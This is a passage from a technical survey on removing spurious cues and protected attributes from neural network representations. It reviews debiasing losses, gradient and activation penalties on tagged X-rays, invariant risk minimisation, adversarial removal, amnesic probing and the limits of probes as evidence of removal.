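| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 92.3% | 53.2% |
| Focal loss, weak model trained first | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Focal loss, both trained together | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% |

The debiased models handled the counter-examples better, and a probe could extract the cue from them more easily. All eight debiased models in this experiment had higher compression than the ordinary one, both for this cue and for a stricter one in which the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise. Probe results for nine other linguistic properties, such as tense, changed little on average, so debiasing did not make linguistic information easier to extract in general.

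The relation between the two effects is less certain. Mendelson and Belinkov correlated compression with improvement on the difficult test sets for seven combinations of cue and data, and six of the correlations were positive. But each correlation compares only six to eight models, and none is significant at the usual 5% level. On SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, two debiased models improved on the counter-examples although the cue was harder to extract than in the ordinary model. For negation words on MNLI, the correlation was negative because the cue became easier to extract even in some models that did not improve. Better evidence comes from varying a single method, the focal loss, where raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 4 made both kinds of overlap steadily easier to extract.

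These training methods may encourage the main model to detect overlap. Suppose that the hypothesis follows in 90% of overlapping pairs, and that the weak model gives "follows" a probability of 0.9 for all of them. With $\gamma = 1$, the pairs where it follows have a total weight of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ and the counter-examples have $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, so overlap no longer predicts the label. With $\gamma = 2$, the totals are 0.009 and 0.081, so overlap predicts that the hypothesis does *not* follow, and detecting it helps the main model. A product of experts can have a similar effect. If the weak model's probability is 90% when the true share is 80%, the main model must reduce the odds for overlapping pairs from 9 to 4, which requires it to detect overlap.

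Mendelson and Belinkov did not test this explanation, but it affects how to interpret the HANS scores in the table. Those scores cover only pairs in which the hypothesis does not follow from the premise, so a model that had learned the reversed rule would also do well. The mechanism would resemble the one that Lohaus and colleagues found on CelebA, where networks encoded gender more clearly because they needed it to correct their outputs, and neither mechanism is rerouting.

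### Moving the representations themselves

Developers can add a loss term that discourages the model from encoding a spurious cue in its representation. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* that earlier methods only adjust how likely each label is given the cue, and leave the cue in the representation. Their method uses contrastive learning, which makes the representations of some examples more similar and those of others less similar.

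They first collect training examples on which a weak model is confident and wrong. For each example $x$, they choose partners from this collection that have the same label but differ from $x$ as much as possible in the cue. They also choose an opponent with a different label that is as close as possible to $x$ in the weak model's representation. They choose new opponents in each round of training because the cues that influence a model change as it learns. Suppose $x$ is a pair of sentences that share many words, and the second follows from the first. Its partner could be a pair that shares few words but where the second sentence still follows, and its opponent could be a pair that shares many words but where the second sentence does not follow. A representation organised by word overlap would put $x$ near its opponent and far from its partner, which makes the loss high.

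On MNLI, Lyu and colleagues' method reduced the compression for overlap from 3.29 with ordinary training to 2.79, while three earlier methods raised it to between 3.68 and 4.34. For negation words, it fell from 2.44 to 1.88. Lyu and colleagues also report better accuracy than earlier methods on data from outside the training distribution, with no loss on ordinary test data, so a model can become more robust without the cue becoming more accessible. The cue is still present, because a probe detected overlap with 85% accuracy. This is down from 89%, but higher than Mendelson and Belinkov found in BERT before any training on the task. Lyu and colleagues also add the collected counter-examples to the training data a second time, which could explain part of the improvement without any change in what the representation encodes.

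### Gradients on marked pixels

With images, developers can often point to the spurious feature. If a hospital's tag is in the corner of an X-ray, they can mark those pixels in a mask $M$, which is 1 on the tag and 0 elsewhere. A method from 2017 by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, called "right for the right reasons", penalises the gradient of the outputs with respect to the marked pixels:

$$L_{RRR} = \sum_{i,j}\left[M \odot \sum_{k}\frac{\partial f(X)_k}{\partial X}\right]_{ij}^2.$$

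Here $i$ and $j$ locate a pixel, $k$ runs over the classes, and $\odot$ multiplies the two grids position by position. The network still receives the whole image, but training discourages it from responding to small changes in the tag.

The tag enters the network only through the marked pixels, so the penalty covers every path the tag could take. However, the penalty measures only slopes at the training images. Suppose $t$ is 0 for one tag and 1 for the other, and a network has a single output. If the output is $f = t$, the slope is 1 and the penalty is 1. If the output is $f = \sigma(20(t - 0.5))$, it is 0.00005 for one tag and 0.99995 for the other, so it depends on the tag just as completely. But its slope at both values is only about 0.0009, which gives a penalty below one millionth, because the output changes steeply only between the two values, where there are no images. The formula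 also adds the gradients of all classes before squaring, so a pixel that raises one class's score and lowers another's by the same amount adds nothing to the penalty.

### Tags that reappear in deeper layers

Zhang, Williams and Toni (2024), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, stamped a text tag on each of 5,232 chest X-rays of children, used for detecting pneumonia, and 8,260 knee X-rays, used for grading osteoarthritis on a five-step scale. Healthy chests got "ABC", those with pneumonia got "XYZ", and each knee grade had its own string. They noticed that networks with small gradients on the tag could still respond strongly to it in deeper layers.

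Their remedy penalises the activations directly. Layers in a convolutional network keep the spatial arrangement of the image, so the part of a layer that corresponds to the tag is easy to find. For each chosen layer $l$, they add up the activations of all channels to get a map $A^l$. They widen the mask by one pixel on each side, shrink it to the size of the map with an operation $D$, and penalise

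$$L_{TAP} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big\lVert D(M,l)\odot A^l\big\rVert_1,$$

the total activation under the mask, averaged over $L$ layers. In ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, for example, they penalise the output of each of the four main blocks, which are spread over the depth of the network. This needs no gradients of gradients, and training takes about a quarter as long as with the input-gradient method.

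Zhang and colleagues prove that suppressing all the activations a pixel can reach is enough to remove its gradient, but the penalty they use in practice covers only some of those activations. Each convolution mixes a pixel with its neighbours, so after three layers with filters three pixels wide, a pixel can influence seven positions along each axis of the map. A mask widened by one pixel on each side covers three of these positions and leaves the other four unpenalised.

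To check whether a network uses the tags, they swap the two strings on the chest test images and assign the five strings at random on the knee test images. A network that ignores the tags should give the same answers. The table shows the scores with the original and changed tags. Chest scores are F-scores, where 1 is perfect, and knee scores are the average error in grades, where 0 is perfect.

| Task and training | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
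|---|---|---|---|
| Chests, no penalty | 0.99 → 0.43 | 0.97 → 0.71 | 0.99 → 0.72 |
| Chests, input-gradient penalty | 0.99 → 0.43 | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.94 → 0.93 |
| Chests, activation penalty | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.93 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.92 |
| Knees, no penalty | 0.00 → 1.65 | 0.00 → 1.64 | 0.00 → 1.59 |
| Knees, input-gradient penalty | 1.18 → 1.23 | 0.82 → 1.22 | 0.28 → 1.17 |
| Knees, activation penalty | 0.60 → 0.62 | 0.60 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.59 |

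With the activation penalty, every network did about as well on changed tags as networks trained on clean images, although VGG-16 still gained something from the knee tags. The input-gradient penalty worked for two of the three networks on chest images and for none on knee images. Zhang and colleagues chose each penalty's strength by its results on validation images with changed tags, which gave a weight of $10^{-7}$ for the input-gradient penalty on DenseNet-121 with chest images. That network scored almost exactly the same as one with no penalty, so its failure is not evidence of rerouting.

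The activation penalty has weaknesses too. DenseNet-121's error on knees rose from 0.53 to 0.85 when a vertical stripe replaced the text tag as the spurious feature. The method also depends on masks that cover the right pixels. Zhang and colleagues replaced hand-made masks with ones from a teacher network, trained on a clean set one hundredth the size of the main data. With these masks, DenseNet-121's score on chests changed only from 0.95 to 0.94, but with random masks it fell from 0.99 to 0.30. Enlarging the masks did not compensate for poor placement, and it made some networks rely more on the tags.

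### Whether a response to the tag proves use

Pictures of the activations suggest that the tag reappears after the gradient penalty suppresses it. The extended version of the work, *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals* (2023), measures this as the share of the tag's area that falls within the strongest 25% of gradients or activations. This share would be about 25% if the tag's location made no difference.

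| Network and training | Share in input gradients | Share in activations, from early to late | Score, original → changed tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, knees, gradient penalty | 2% | 99%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 0.28 → 1.17 (error) |
| ResNet-18, chests, gradient penalty | 2% | 98%, 89%, 94%, 41% | 0.92 → 0.89 (F-score) |
| ResNet-18, chests, trained on clean images | 0% | 97%, 82%, 84%, 6% | 0.93 → 0.92 (F-score) |
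| DenseNet-121, knees, activation penalty | 0% | 74%, 79%, 99%, 0% | 0.60 → 0.62 (error) |

A layer can respond strongly to a tag even if the network does not use the tag to reach its answer. The network trained on clean images could not have learned what the tags mean, yet its early layers respond strongly to them, probably because bright letters on a dark background stand out. The knee network with the activation penalty still responds to the tag at the third depth, but changing the tag hardly affects its answers. Every image carries a tag, and only the choice of string reveals the label. A layer that responds strongly to both "ABC" and "XYZ" may not distinguish them, and the share cannot show whether it does, because it measures only where the layer responds.

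The VGG-16 result on knees is the most informative, because the permutation test shows that the network used the tag even though the gradients do not. Without a penalty, 66% of the tag's area was among the strongest gradients. The penalty reduced this to 2%, almost the same as after training on clean images, but the network's error quadrupled when the tags changed. A penalty on slopes would allow this if the network's output were flat around each tag but differed between tags, as in the example with $t$. Zhang and colleagues did not test for that shape. The share also ranks gradients without measuring their size, so small gradients on the tag may have remained and mattered. In either case, the network kept using the penalised pixels in a way that the penalty did not register, rather than bypassing them as it would in rerouting.

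### A penalty on chosen latent dimensions

The methods above need a person to mark the spurious feature. In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) try to locate it automatically among the latent dimensions of a variational autoencoder, the short list of numbers into which the network compresses each input. A setting $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps these numbers close to independent standard normal variables. Higher values of $\beta$ encourage disentanglement, in which each dimension describes a separate property such as colour or shape.

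They assume that spurious features correlate with the label more strongly than the intended ones do. For each dimension $j$ they compute the size of its correlation with the label, $v_j$. During training they add random noise of size $\alpha v_j$ to that dimension, and penalise the classifier if its answer changes. For small noise, this is approximately equivalent to adding

$$\alpha^2 \sum_j v_j^2\,\lVert J_j\rVert^2$$

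to the loss, along with a term for curvature. $J_j$ is column $j$ of the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every output with respect to every latent dimension. In a test with coloured digits, the dimension for colour had a correlation of about 0.72. A dimension with a correlation of 0.1 would receive about one fiftieth of that penalty for the same slope, so the classifier can use it almost freely.

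The free units here are the dimensions with low correlation, and the encoder can spread the colour across them. Suppose one dimension holds the colour, has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, and has a weight of 1 in the classifier. The penalty is $0.8^2 = 0.64$, ignoring $\alpha$. If the encoder mixes this dimension with 15 others of equal variance that are unrelated to the label, so that each of the 16 new dimensions contains an equal part of the colour, each has a correlation of $0.8/4 = 0.2$. The classifier can still recover the colour exactly by giving each a weight of $1/4$. The penalty falls to $16 \times 0.2^2 \times (1/4)^2 = 0.04$, although no information has been lost and the classifier depends on colour as much as before.

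Pal and colleagues observed this kind of failure when $\beta$ was small. Many dimensions shared the correlation, and accuracy on digits with reversed colours fell to about 10%, no better than with ordinary training. When $\beta$ was 1 or more, a single dimension held the colour and accuracy rose towards 75%, the best possible on this task without using colour. Spreading the correlation across dimensions may not fully explain the failure, because a weak $\beta$ also lets the encoder enlarge its outputs. If the values in the colour dimension double, the classifier needs only half the slope to use them, and the penalty falls to a quarter while the correlation stays the same.

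The results on photographs follow a similar pattern. In Waterbirds, a set of images in which the background predicts the type of bird, Pal and colleagues trained only on water birds over water and land birds over land, then measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Their method reached 31%, against 24% for ordinary training and 50% for guessing. They attribute the low accuracy to the background being spread over the image and hard to isolate in a few dimensions. On a CelebA task where hair colour was the label and gender the spurious cue, the method reached 59%, against 28% for ordinary training. With features from a pretrained network it reached 87% on Waterbirds, but the training data for that test included birds on the wrong backgrounds, and ordinary training already scored 73%.

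The penalty also relies on the most predictive dimension being the spurious one. If a digit's shape predicted the label better than its colour, the penalty would fall most heavily on shape. When colour was uninformative, accuracy on ordinary test digits was about five percentage points lower with the method than with ordinary training.

An older method, Chroma-VAE, divides the latent dimensions into a spurious part, which it discards, and a core part, which it gives to a new classifier. Pal and colleagues report that the core part still contains the spurious feature on a smaller scale. The new classifier compares an image with its nearest neighbours, and a number shrunk to a hundredth of its size barely affects those distances. A logistic regression can multiply the number by a hundred and use it again. When Pal and colleagues replaced the nearest-neighbour classifier with a logistic regression,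 the method lost most of its robustness.

### Invariance across training environments

Developers often have data from several sources, called environments, such as X-rays from different hospitals. The signs of a disease should predict it in the same way everywhere, while the link between a tag and the disease differs from one hospital to another. Invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and three co-authors proposed in 2019, uses this difference instead of a mask or a list of cues. The aim is a representation $\Phi$ for which one and the same output head $\beta$ is the best possible in every environment. The practical version, as Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, give it, is

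$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\Big[R^e(\Phi,\beta)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_\beta R^e(\Phi,\beta)\big\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of training environments and $R^e$ is the loss in environment $e$. If the head is already the best one for that environment, changing it slightly brings no improvement, so the gradient is zero.

Suppose a label $y$ is 1 or −1, and a cue has mean $\mu y$ and variance 1. The best weight for the cue is then $2\mu$. If $\mu$ is 2 in one hospital and 1 in another, the best weights are 4 and 2, so a single head that uses this cue can't have zero penalty in both hospitals.

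A model can use two spurious cues together without incurring a penalty. Let their values of $\mu$ be $(2, 1)$ in one hospital and $(1, 2)$ in the other, with independent noise. The combination $(\text{cue}_1 + \text{cue}_2)/\sqrt{2}$ has $\mu = 3/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.12$ in both, so the same head is best in both and the penalty is zero. In a new hospital where both cues point the other way, relying on them makes the head's predictions worse. A third training hospital with values $(2, 2)$ would have made the penalty for this combination nonzero, because $\mu$ there is 2.83. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, apart from special cases, a linear model needs more training environments than spurious dimensions to be sure of excluding them all. Without that many, some solution uses spurious dimensions, has zero penalty and has a lower training loss than the intended one, so minimising the objective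 favours it.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the practical formula can also miss the intended invariance, even in very simple problems, and can generalise worse than ordinary training. The formula is also very sensitive to which examples are in the sample. A network can even satisfy the penalty by learning nothing. In tests on coloured digits in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), ordinary training had a loss of 0.36 on the training data and 1.44 on the test data. One version of invariant risk minimisation had a loss of 0.69 on both, the same as a model that gives each of two classes a probability of one half. The alternative objective proposed in that paper had a test loss of 0.64, compared with 0.58 for an ideal reference model.

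### A network that ignores the cue only where training looks

More environments solve the problem for linear models, but Rosenfeld and colleagues show that they need not solve it for flexible ones such as neural networks. They construct a network that has almost no penalty in training and still depends on the cues elsewhere. Let $z_c$ be the features that predict the label everywhere and $z_e$ the spurious ones. Around the typical values of $z_e$ in each training environment they draw a ball large enough to contain nearly all of that environment's data. The representation then follows two rules:

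- If $z_e$ is inside one of the balls, pass on $z_c$ only.
- If $z_e$ is outside all of them, pass on both $z_c$ and $z_e$.

The head is the one that ordinary training would find, with weights for both kinds of feature. On nearly all training data it receives no spurious features and behaves exactly like the intended predictor. With $d$ spurious dimensions of variance 1, the share of training data on which it behaves differently is at most

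$$p = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,\min\big(\epsilon-1,\,(\epsilon-1)^2\big)}{8}\right),$$

where $\epsilon > 1$ sets the size of the balls. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 1.5$, this is less than three in a hundred trillion, and the penalty shrinks with $p^2$. In a new environment far enough from all the training ones, almost every input falls outside the balls, so the network behaves like one from ordinary training. If the cues there point strongly enough the other way, and each training environment had made them reasonably predictive, the network is wrong on about 97.5% of inputs or more. For X-rays, this would be a network that ignores tags from the hospitals in its training data and relies on tags from any other hospital.

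This is only analogous to rerouting, because the penalty leaves out inputs rather than units. In the two-unit network, every training example pushed the free unit to take over from the penalised one. Here, inputs outside the balls hardly ever occur in training, so training has little effect on whether the network uses the cues there. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that the objective will often favour their network, since using the cues lowers the loss on those rare inputs. But they also calculate that developers would need exponentially many samples to distinguish it from the intended predictor. With a realistic amount of data, the outcome depends on the architecture and the optimiser, which the theorem does not cover. The theorem proves that a network can fail despite a low penalty, but it does not prove that training tends to produce such a network.

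Measuring more units does not close this gap. When an adversary is trained on X-rays from ten hospitals to remove the tag's information from a full cut, it still receives only representations of those X-rays. The data processing inequality then limits what the output reveals about the tag for similar images, but this limit is not guaranteed for an eleventh hospital whose images make the network compute something different.

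## Testing whether information was removed, missed or left unused

Elazar and Goldberg used tweets to test whether the attribute is gone when an adversary ends training at chance. Their encoder was an LSTM, which processes a text one word at a time and updates a list of numbers as it goes. The final list was the representation. The task was to predict from a tweet's words whether the emojis removed from it were positive or negative. The protected attribute was the author's race, black or white, which the creators of the data had inferred from location and choice of words. The 166,000 training tweets were split equally by race and by sentiment, so guessing either one gives 50% accuracy.

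Without adversarial training, a fresh probe predicted race from the representation with 64.5% accuracy. With it, the adversary's own accuracy ended at 49.0%, about chance, but a fresh probe with the same architecture, trained on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. Adversarial training had removed a little over half of the probe's advantage over guessing.

The gap between 49.0% and 56.0% arose because the adversary did not find existing weights that predict race better than chance. It probably missed them because the encoder kept changing while the adversary learned. Rerouting cannot explain the gap, because the adversary received the whole representation, which was also the output head's only input, so no units escaped the penalty. The adversary's capacity cannot explain it either, since the probe had the same capacity.

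The same thing happened on a second task, predicting whether a tweet had mentioned another user. For gender and age, Elazar and Goldberg used a smaller collection of tweets by 436 people. The adversary's accuracy ended near 50% in all four experiments.

| Task and attribute | Network trained to predict the attribute | Probe, no adversary | Probe, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
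| Mentions, race | 83.9% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Elazar and Goldberg found that race information remained even in the encodings of tweets that the encoder and adversary had trained on. A probe trained on 90% of these tweets predicted race in the other 10% with 62.2% accuracy on the sentiment task, so overfitting was not the cause. The tweets for which probes consistently predicted race correctly contained rarer words than the others. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that rare words had received too few training updates to lose their association with one group.

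A stronger adversary helped only in some cases. The default adversary had 300 hidden units, and Elazar and Goldberg tried up to 8,000. No larger size reduced the leakage of race on the sentiment task. For gender, 8,000 units lowered the probe's accuracy from 58.5% to 55.4%. For age, 500 units lowered it from 57.3% to 54.3%, but 5,000 raised it to 60.2%, higher than with no adversary. Giving the adversary's loss five times its usual weight stopped the network from learning the sentiment task. Training five adversaries at once, each from different random starting weights, lowered the leakage of race to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn the task. The sampling error on 10,000 test tweets is about ±1 point, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but no setting removed the leakage completely.

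### Whether the leak holds for other people's texts

Probing can also overestimate how much information remains. In the follow-up *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) suspected that the probes for gender and age had learned peculiarities of one collection of tweets. They trained probes on that collection and tested them on texts from elsewhere.

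| Test texts | Age, no adversary | Age, adversary | Gender, no adversary | Gender, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tweets, same collection | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| Tweets by 100 new authors | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Tweets from another collection | – | – | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

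Outside the original collection, most probes performed close to chance. This was also true for the network without an adversary, so there may have been little general information about gender or age to remove. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the leakage was confined to one sample and would not bias decisions about new texts.

The test does not fully support that conclusion. A probe trained on tweets can only apply the pattern it learned from them. If the encoder represents an author's age differently in hotel reviews, the probe will miss it, while a new probe trained on reviews might find it. The results also include one clear exception. After adversarial training, the age probe did better on blogs than on held-out tweets from its own collection.

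The finding about race has stronger support. Elazar and Goldberg tested it on another 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, and the probe's accuracy was 59.7%, higher than the original 56.0%. Barrett and colleagues did not test race. The two results are compatible, because the race labels came partly from the wording of the tweets, and new tweets from the same source have the same link between wording and label. The gender and age labels described a few hundred people, whose habits may not be typical. Neither study tested whether the leakage of race carries over to texts from another source.

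### How the result depends on the probe

A failed probe is weak evidence of removal, and information theory gives the reason. For any probe $r$ that assigns probabilities to the attribute $a$ given the representation $h$,

$$I(h;a) \;\ge\; H(a) - \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 r(a \mid h)\big].$$

The last term is the probe's average loss in bits. If the attribute splits people into two equal groups and the probe's loss is 0.95 bits, the representation contains at least 0.05 bits about the attribute. A better probe might show that it contains much more. In *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) derive adversarial training from this relation. They point out that a weak or badly trained adversary gives the encoder poor gradients because the adversary's loss is far above the minimum.

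Moyer and colleagues compared three methods of removing information by training new probes on the finished representations. The probes ranged from a logistic regression, with no hidden layers, to a network with three. On census data from 45,222 people, always guessing the more common gender is right 67.5% of the time. A probe predicted gender with 88.8% accuracy after the adversarial method of Xie and colleagues, 88.2% after the older variational fair autoencoder, and 77.6% after Moyer and colleagues' own method, which has no adversary. They could reproduce the low leakage that the autoencoder's creators had reported using a logistic regression, but probes with hidden layers found far more.

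As in the experiment with tweets, the adversary used during training predicted gender badly, while a probe trained afterwards predicted it easily. Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce the much lower leakage that Xie and colleagues had published, although they tried to follow the same design. They suspect that the encoder and adversary got stuck in a poor solution, but acknowledge that they may have accidentally built a stronger probe. The 88.8% may therefore reflect difficult training more than a flaw in the method.

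### Encoded but not used

An attribute is encoded if a probe can recover it, and used if changing it changes the network's output. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found information that was encoded but not used. They studied BERT, whose final layer produces a vector of 768 numbers for each word, from which an output layer predicts the word. A linear probe on these vectors could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. Erasing that information did not make BERT's predictions worse.

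Elazar and colleagues erased a property with iterative nullspace projection. This method trains a linear probe to predict the property, then sets each vector's component along the probe's direction to zero so that the probe no longer works. Other directions may still encode the property, so the method repeats these steps on the changed vectors until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common answer. Because removing directions can harm a network whatever they encode, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

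| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Words predicted correctly before | After erasing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 133 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
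| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from erasing the property. The finding about phrases applies only to the last layer, and only when BERT can see the word it has to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, erasing the start or end of phrases reduced accuracy by about one point, slightly more than removing random directions did. Erasure in the middle layers also mattered. The network may finish using phrase boundaries before the last layer but still encode them there.

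The fall from 94% to 7% overstates what the experiment shows about grammatical relations, because erasing them removed 738 of the 768 directions, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for grammatical relations and the two kinds of part of speech. They found that random removal did more damage than the erasure for two of the three properties, so the method gave no evidence that BERT used those two.

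They then tried two methods that remove less information. For each class, mean projection subtracts the average vector of all the other classes from the class's own average, then removes the resulting direction. For grammatical relations, this removed 41 directions instead of 779. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 79.5%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0%. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about the property, lowered accuracy to 86.8%. So BERT does use grammatical relations, but most of the damage in the first experiment came from removing other information along with them.

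Elazar and colleagues introduced a further control, which gives the network the true value of the erased property as extra inputs and retrains only the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can explain the loss. In the repeat experiment, accuracy recovered to about 97% for all three properties after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% for grammatical relations after the original method.

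Information erased from one layer can become readable again in later layers. After Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The projection used for erasure removes only what a linear probe can read, and later layers can make the remaining information linearly readable again. The projection also wasn't applied to the vectors for the special symbols that BERT adds to every sentence, so information may have bypassed the erasure through them. This is not rerouting, because BERT was not retrained, but probes on later layers would show the same pattern after rerouting.

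Another way to judge use is to measure the angle between the direction of a probe for the task and that of a probe for a spurious cue. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) treats a small angle as a sign that the model relies on the cue. When prefixes such as "Speaker 1:" predicted a review's sentiment in training, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, but one of the models still did 30 points worse on reviews without the prefixes than on reviews with them. A right angle does not rule out use, because a head can add the values along two perpendicular directions and depend fully on both. Each result comes from a single training run.

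### Changing the input, or the strength of the encoding

The most direct way to test whether a network uses an attribute is to change that attribute in the input and leave everything else alone. Zhang and colleagues could do this with their X-rays by swapping one text tag for another. The test covers every path through the network at once and needs no probe. But for many attributes, such as gender in a photograph or race in a tweet, nobody knows exactly which pixels or words to change.

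In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) vary how strongly a network encodes the attribute and observe whether the network's errors change too. Their network had one head to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and another to predict the patient's age. They multiplied the gradient from the age head by a factor before it reached the shared layers. A positive factor trains those layers to encode age, and a negative one works like gradient reversal. They trained five networks at each of 25 settings, then froze the shared layers and trained a new age predictor on them to measure how much age information each network held.

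For each network they also measured how much the rates of correct and false detections differed with age. If these differences are larger in networks that encode age more strongly, the encoding probably contributes to them. They ran the test on the original X-rays, on a version with the age difference between sick and healthy patients widened to 11 years, and on a version with that difference removed.

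| Training data | Correlation between error in predicting age and unfairness | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Wider age difference | −0.67 | less than 0.001 |
| No age difference | 0.12 | 0.22 |

A larger error means weaker encoding, so a negative correlation means that fairness improved as the network lost age information. But the strength of the encoding alone predicted fairness poorly. Among networks that could predict age to within about nine years, the difference in performance per decade of age averaged 1.6% after training on the balanced data and 47% after training on the data with the wider age difference.

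Brown and colleagues found that stronger encoding of race again went with less fairness in detecting enlarged hearts, and that some of the fairer networks were as accurate as the original. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the network for detecting acne encoded age strongly and detected acne less often in older patients. But its fairness did not change systematically with the encoding ($p = 0.07$), so Brown and colleagues conclude that something other than a shortcut through age was responsible for the difference in detection. A weak effect of age remains possible because the p-value is close to the usual threshold of 0.05.

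Their definition of a shortcut also excludes some uses of age. Age can be a legitimate clue to disease, so they count its use as a shortcut only when it makes a network less fair without making it considerably more accurate. A network that uses age throughout could therefore still pass the test.

### An objection to probes as judges of removal

Most of these tests depend on a probe for gender responding only to gender. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that such a probe may also respond to other features, even when gender can be predicted perfectly without them. Their proof covers linear probes trained to maximise the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example.

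In an invented example, a representation has two coordinates, one for smiling and one for gender, and the smile head uses only the first.

| Group | Smile coordinate | Gender coordinate | Smile coordinate after one projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling women | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unsmiling women | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Smiling men | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| Unsmiling men | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The gender coordinate alone separates women from men with a margin of 1. A probe that gives both coordinates equal weight also classifies everyone correctly, and its margin is $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41), the largest possible. The groups nearest the boundary are smiling women and unsmiling men, and for them smiling agrees with gender. The probe therefore uses smiling even though this doesn't improve its accuracy.

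Projection now removes the wrong direction. It replaces the smile coordinate $m$ with $(m-g)/2$, where $g$ is the gender coordinate. The head used to ignore gender but now depends on it, and can no longer distinguish smiling women from unsmiling men. A second round would remove the remaining direction and leave every face at $(0,0)$. Mean projection has a similar weakness when the classes are unbalanced. If 80% of the women smile but only 20% of the men do, the difference between the average woman and the average man points partly along the smile coordinate.

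Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that they had trained not to use the attribute. The attributes were negation words in sentence pairs and the gender or race of people writing tweets. Repeated projection should not have harmed these classifiers, but wherever the attribute and label were correlated, it reduced the sentence classifier to guessing and the tweet classifiers to below 60% accuracy. Under amnesic probing, this drop would have counted as proof that the classifiers used the attribute. Comparison with random directions would not expose the mistake, because the probe's directions do matter for the task. Returning the true attribute values might expose it, since gender alone cannot replace lost information about smiling.

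Stopping the projection early did not help. In an artificial task, the classifier detected number words, and the attribute was sentence length. When accuracy began to fall, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the projection started. Adversarial training had similar problems. It reduced reliance on negation words but did not end it, made no significant difference on the tweets, and caused a classifier that had not used the attribute to start using it.

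The objection also changes the accuracy to expect by chance. If 80% of women and 20% of men in the data are smiling, a probe can predict gender with 80% accuracy from a perfect smile detector that holds no other information about gender. A score of 80% therefore shows neither that removal failed nor that it succeeded. Elazar and Goldberg had already met this problem in a version of their data where race and sentiment were correlated. They trained and tested the probe on balanced tweets so that it could not predict race merely by recognising sentiment.

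Kumar and colleagues also reject leakage as the criterion of failure, because a network can encode an attribute without using it. They propose to examine the groups in which the correlation breaks, here unsmiling women and smiling men. Their spuriousness score is

$$\psi(f) = \left|1 - \frac{\mathrm{Acc}^f(S_{min})}{\mathrm{Acc}^*(S_{min})}\right|,$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}^f(S_{min})$ is the classifier's accuracy on those groups and $\mathrm{Acc}^*(S_{min})$ is the accuracy there of a classifier that does not use the attribute. They estimate the second number by training on people who all have the same value of the attribute, for instance only women. If the two accuracies are 60% and 80%, the score is 0.25. The score measures behaviour, so it cannot reveal which units carried the attribute or whether a penalty moved it. For that, probes are still needed, along with controls for what they respond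 to.

### An order of tests for rerouting

The tests require several networks trained with the penalty and several trained without it. The probes should be tested on people who appear in neither the networks' nor the probes' training data. Women should make up half of those who smile and half of those who do not, so that a probe cannot score above 50% at telling women from men by recognising smiles alone.

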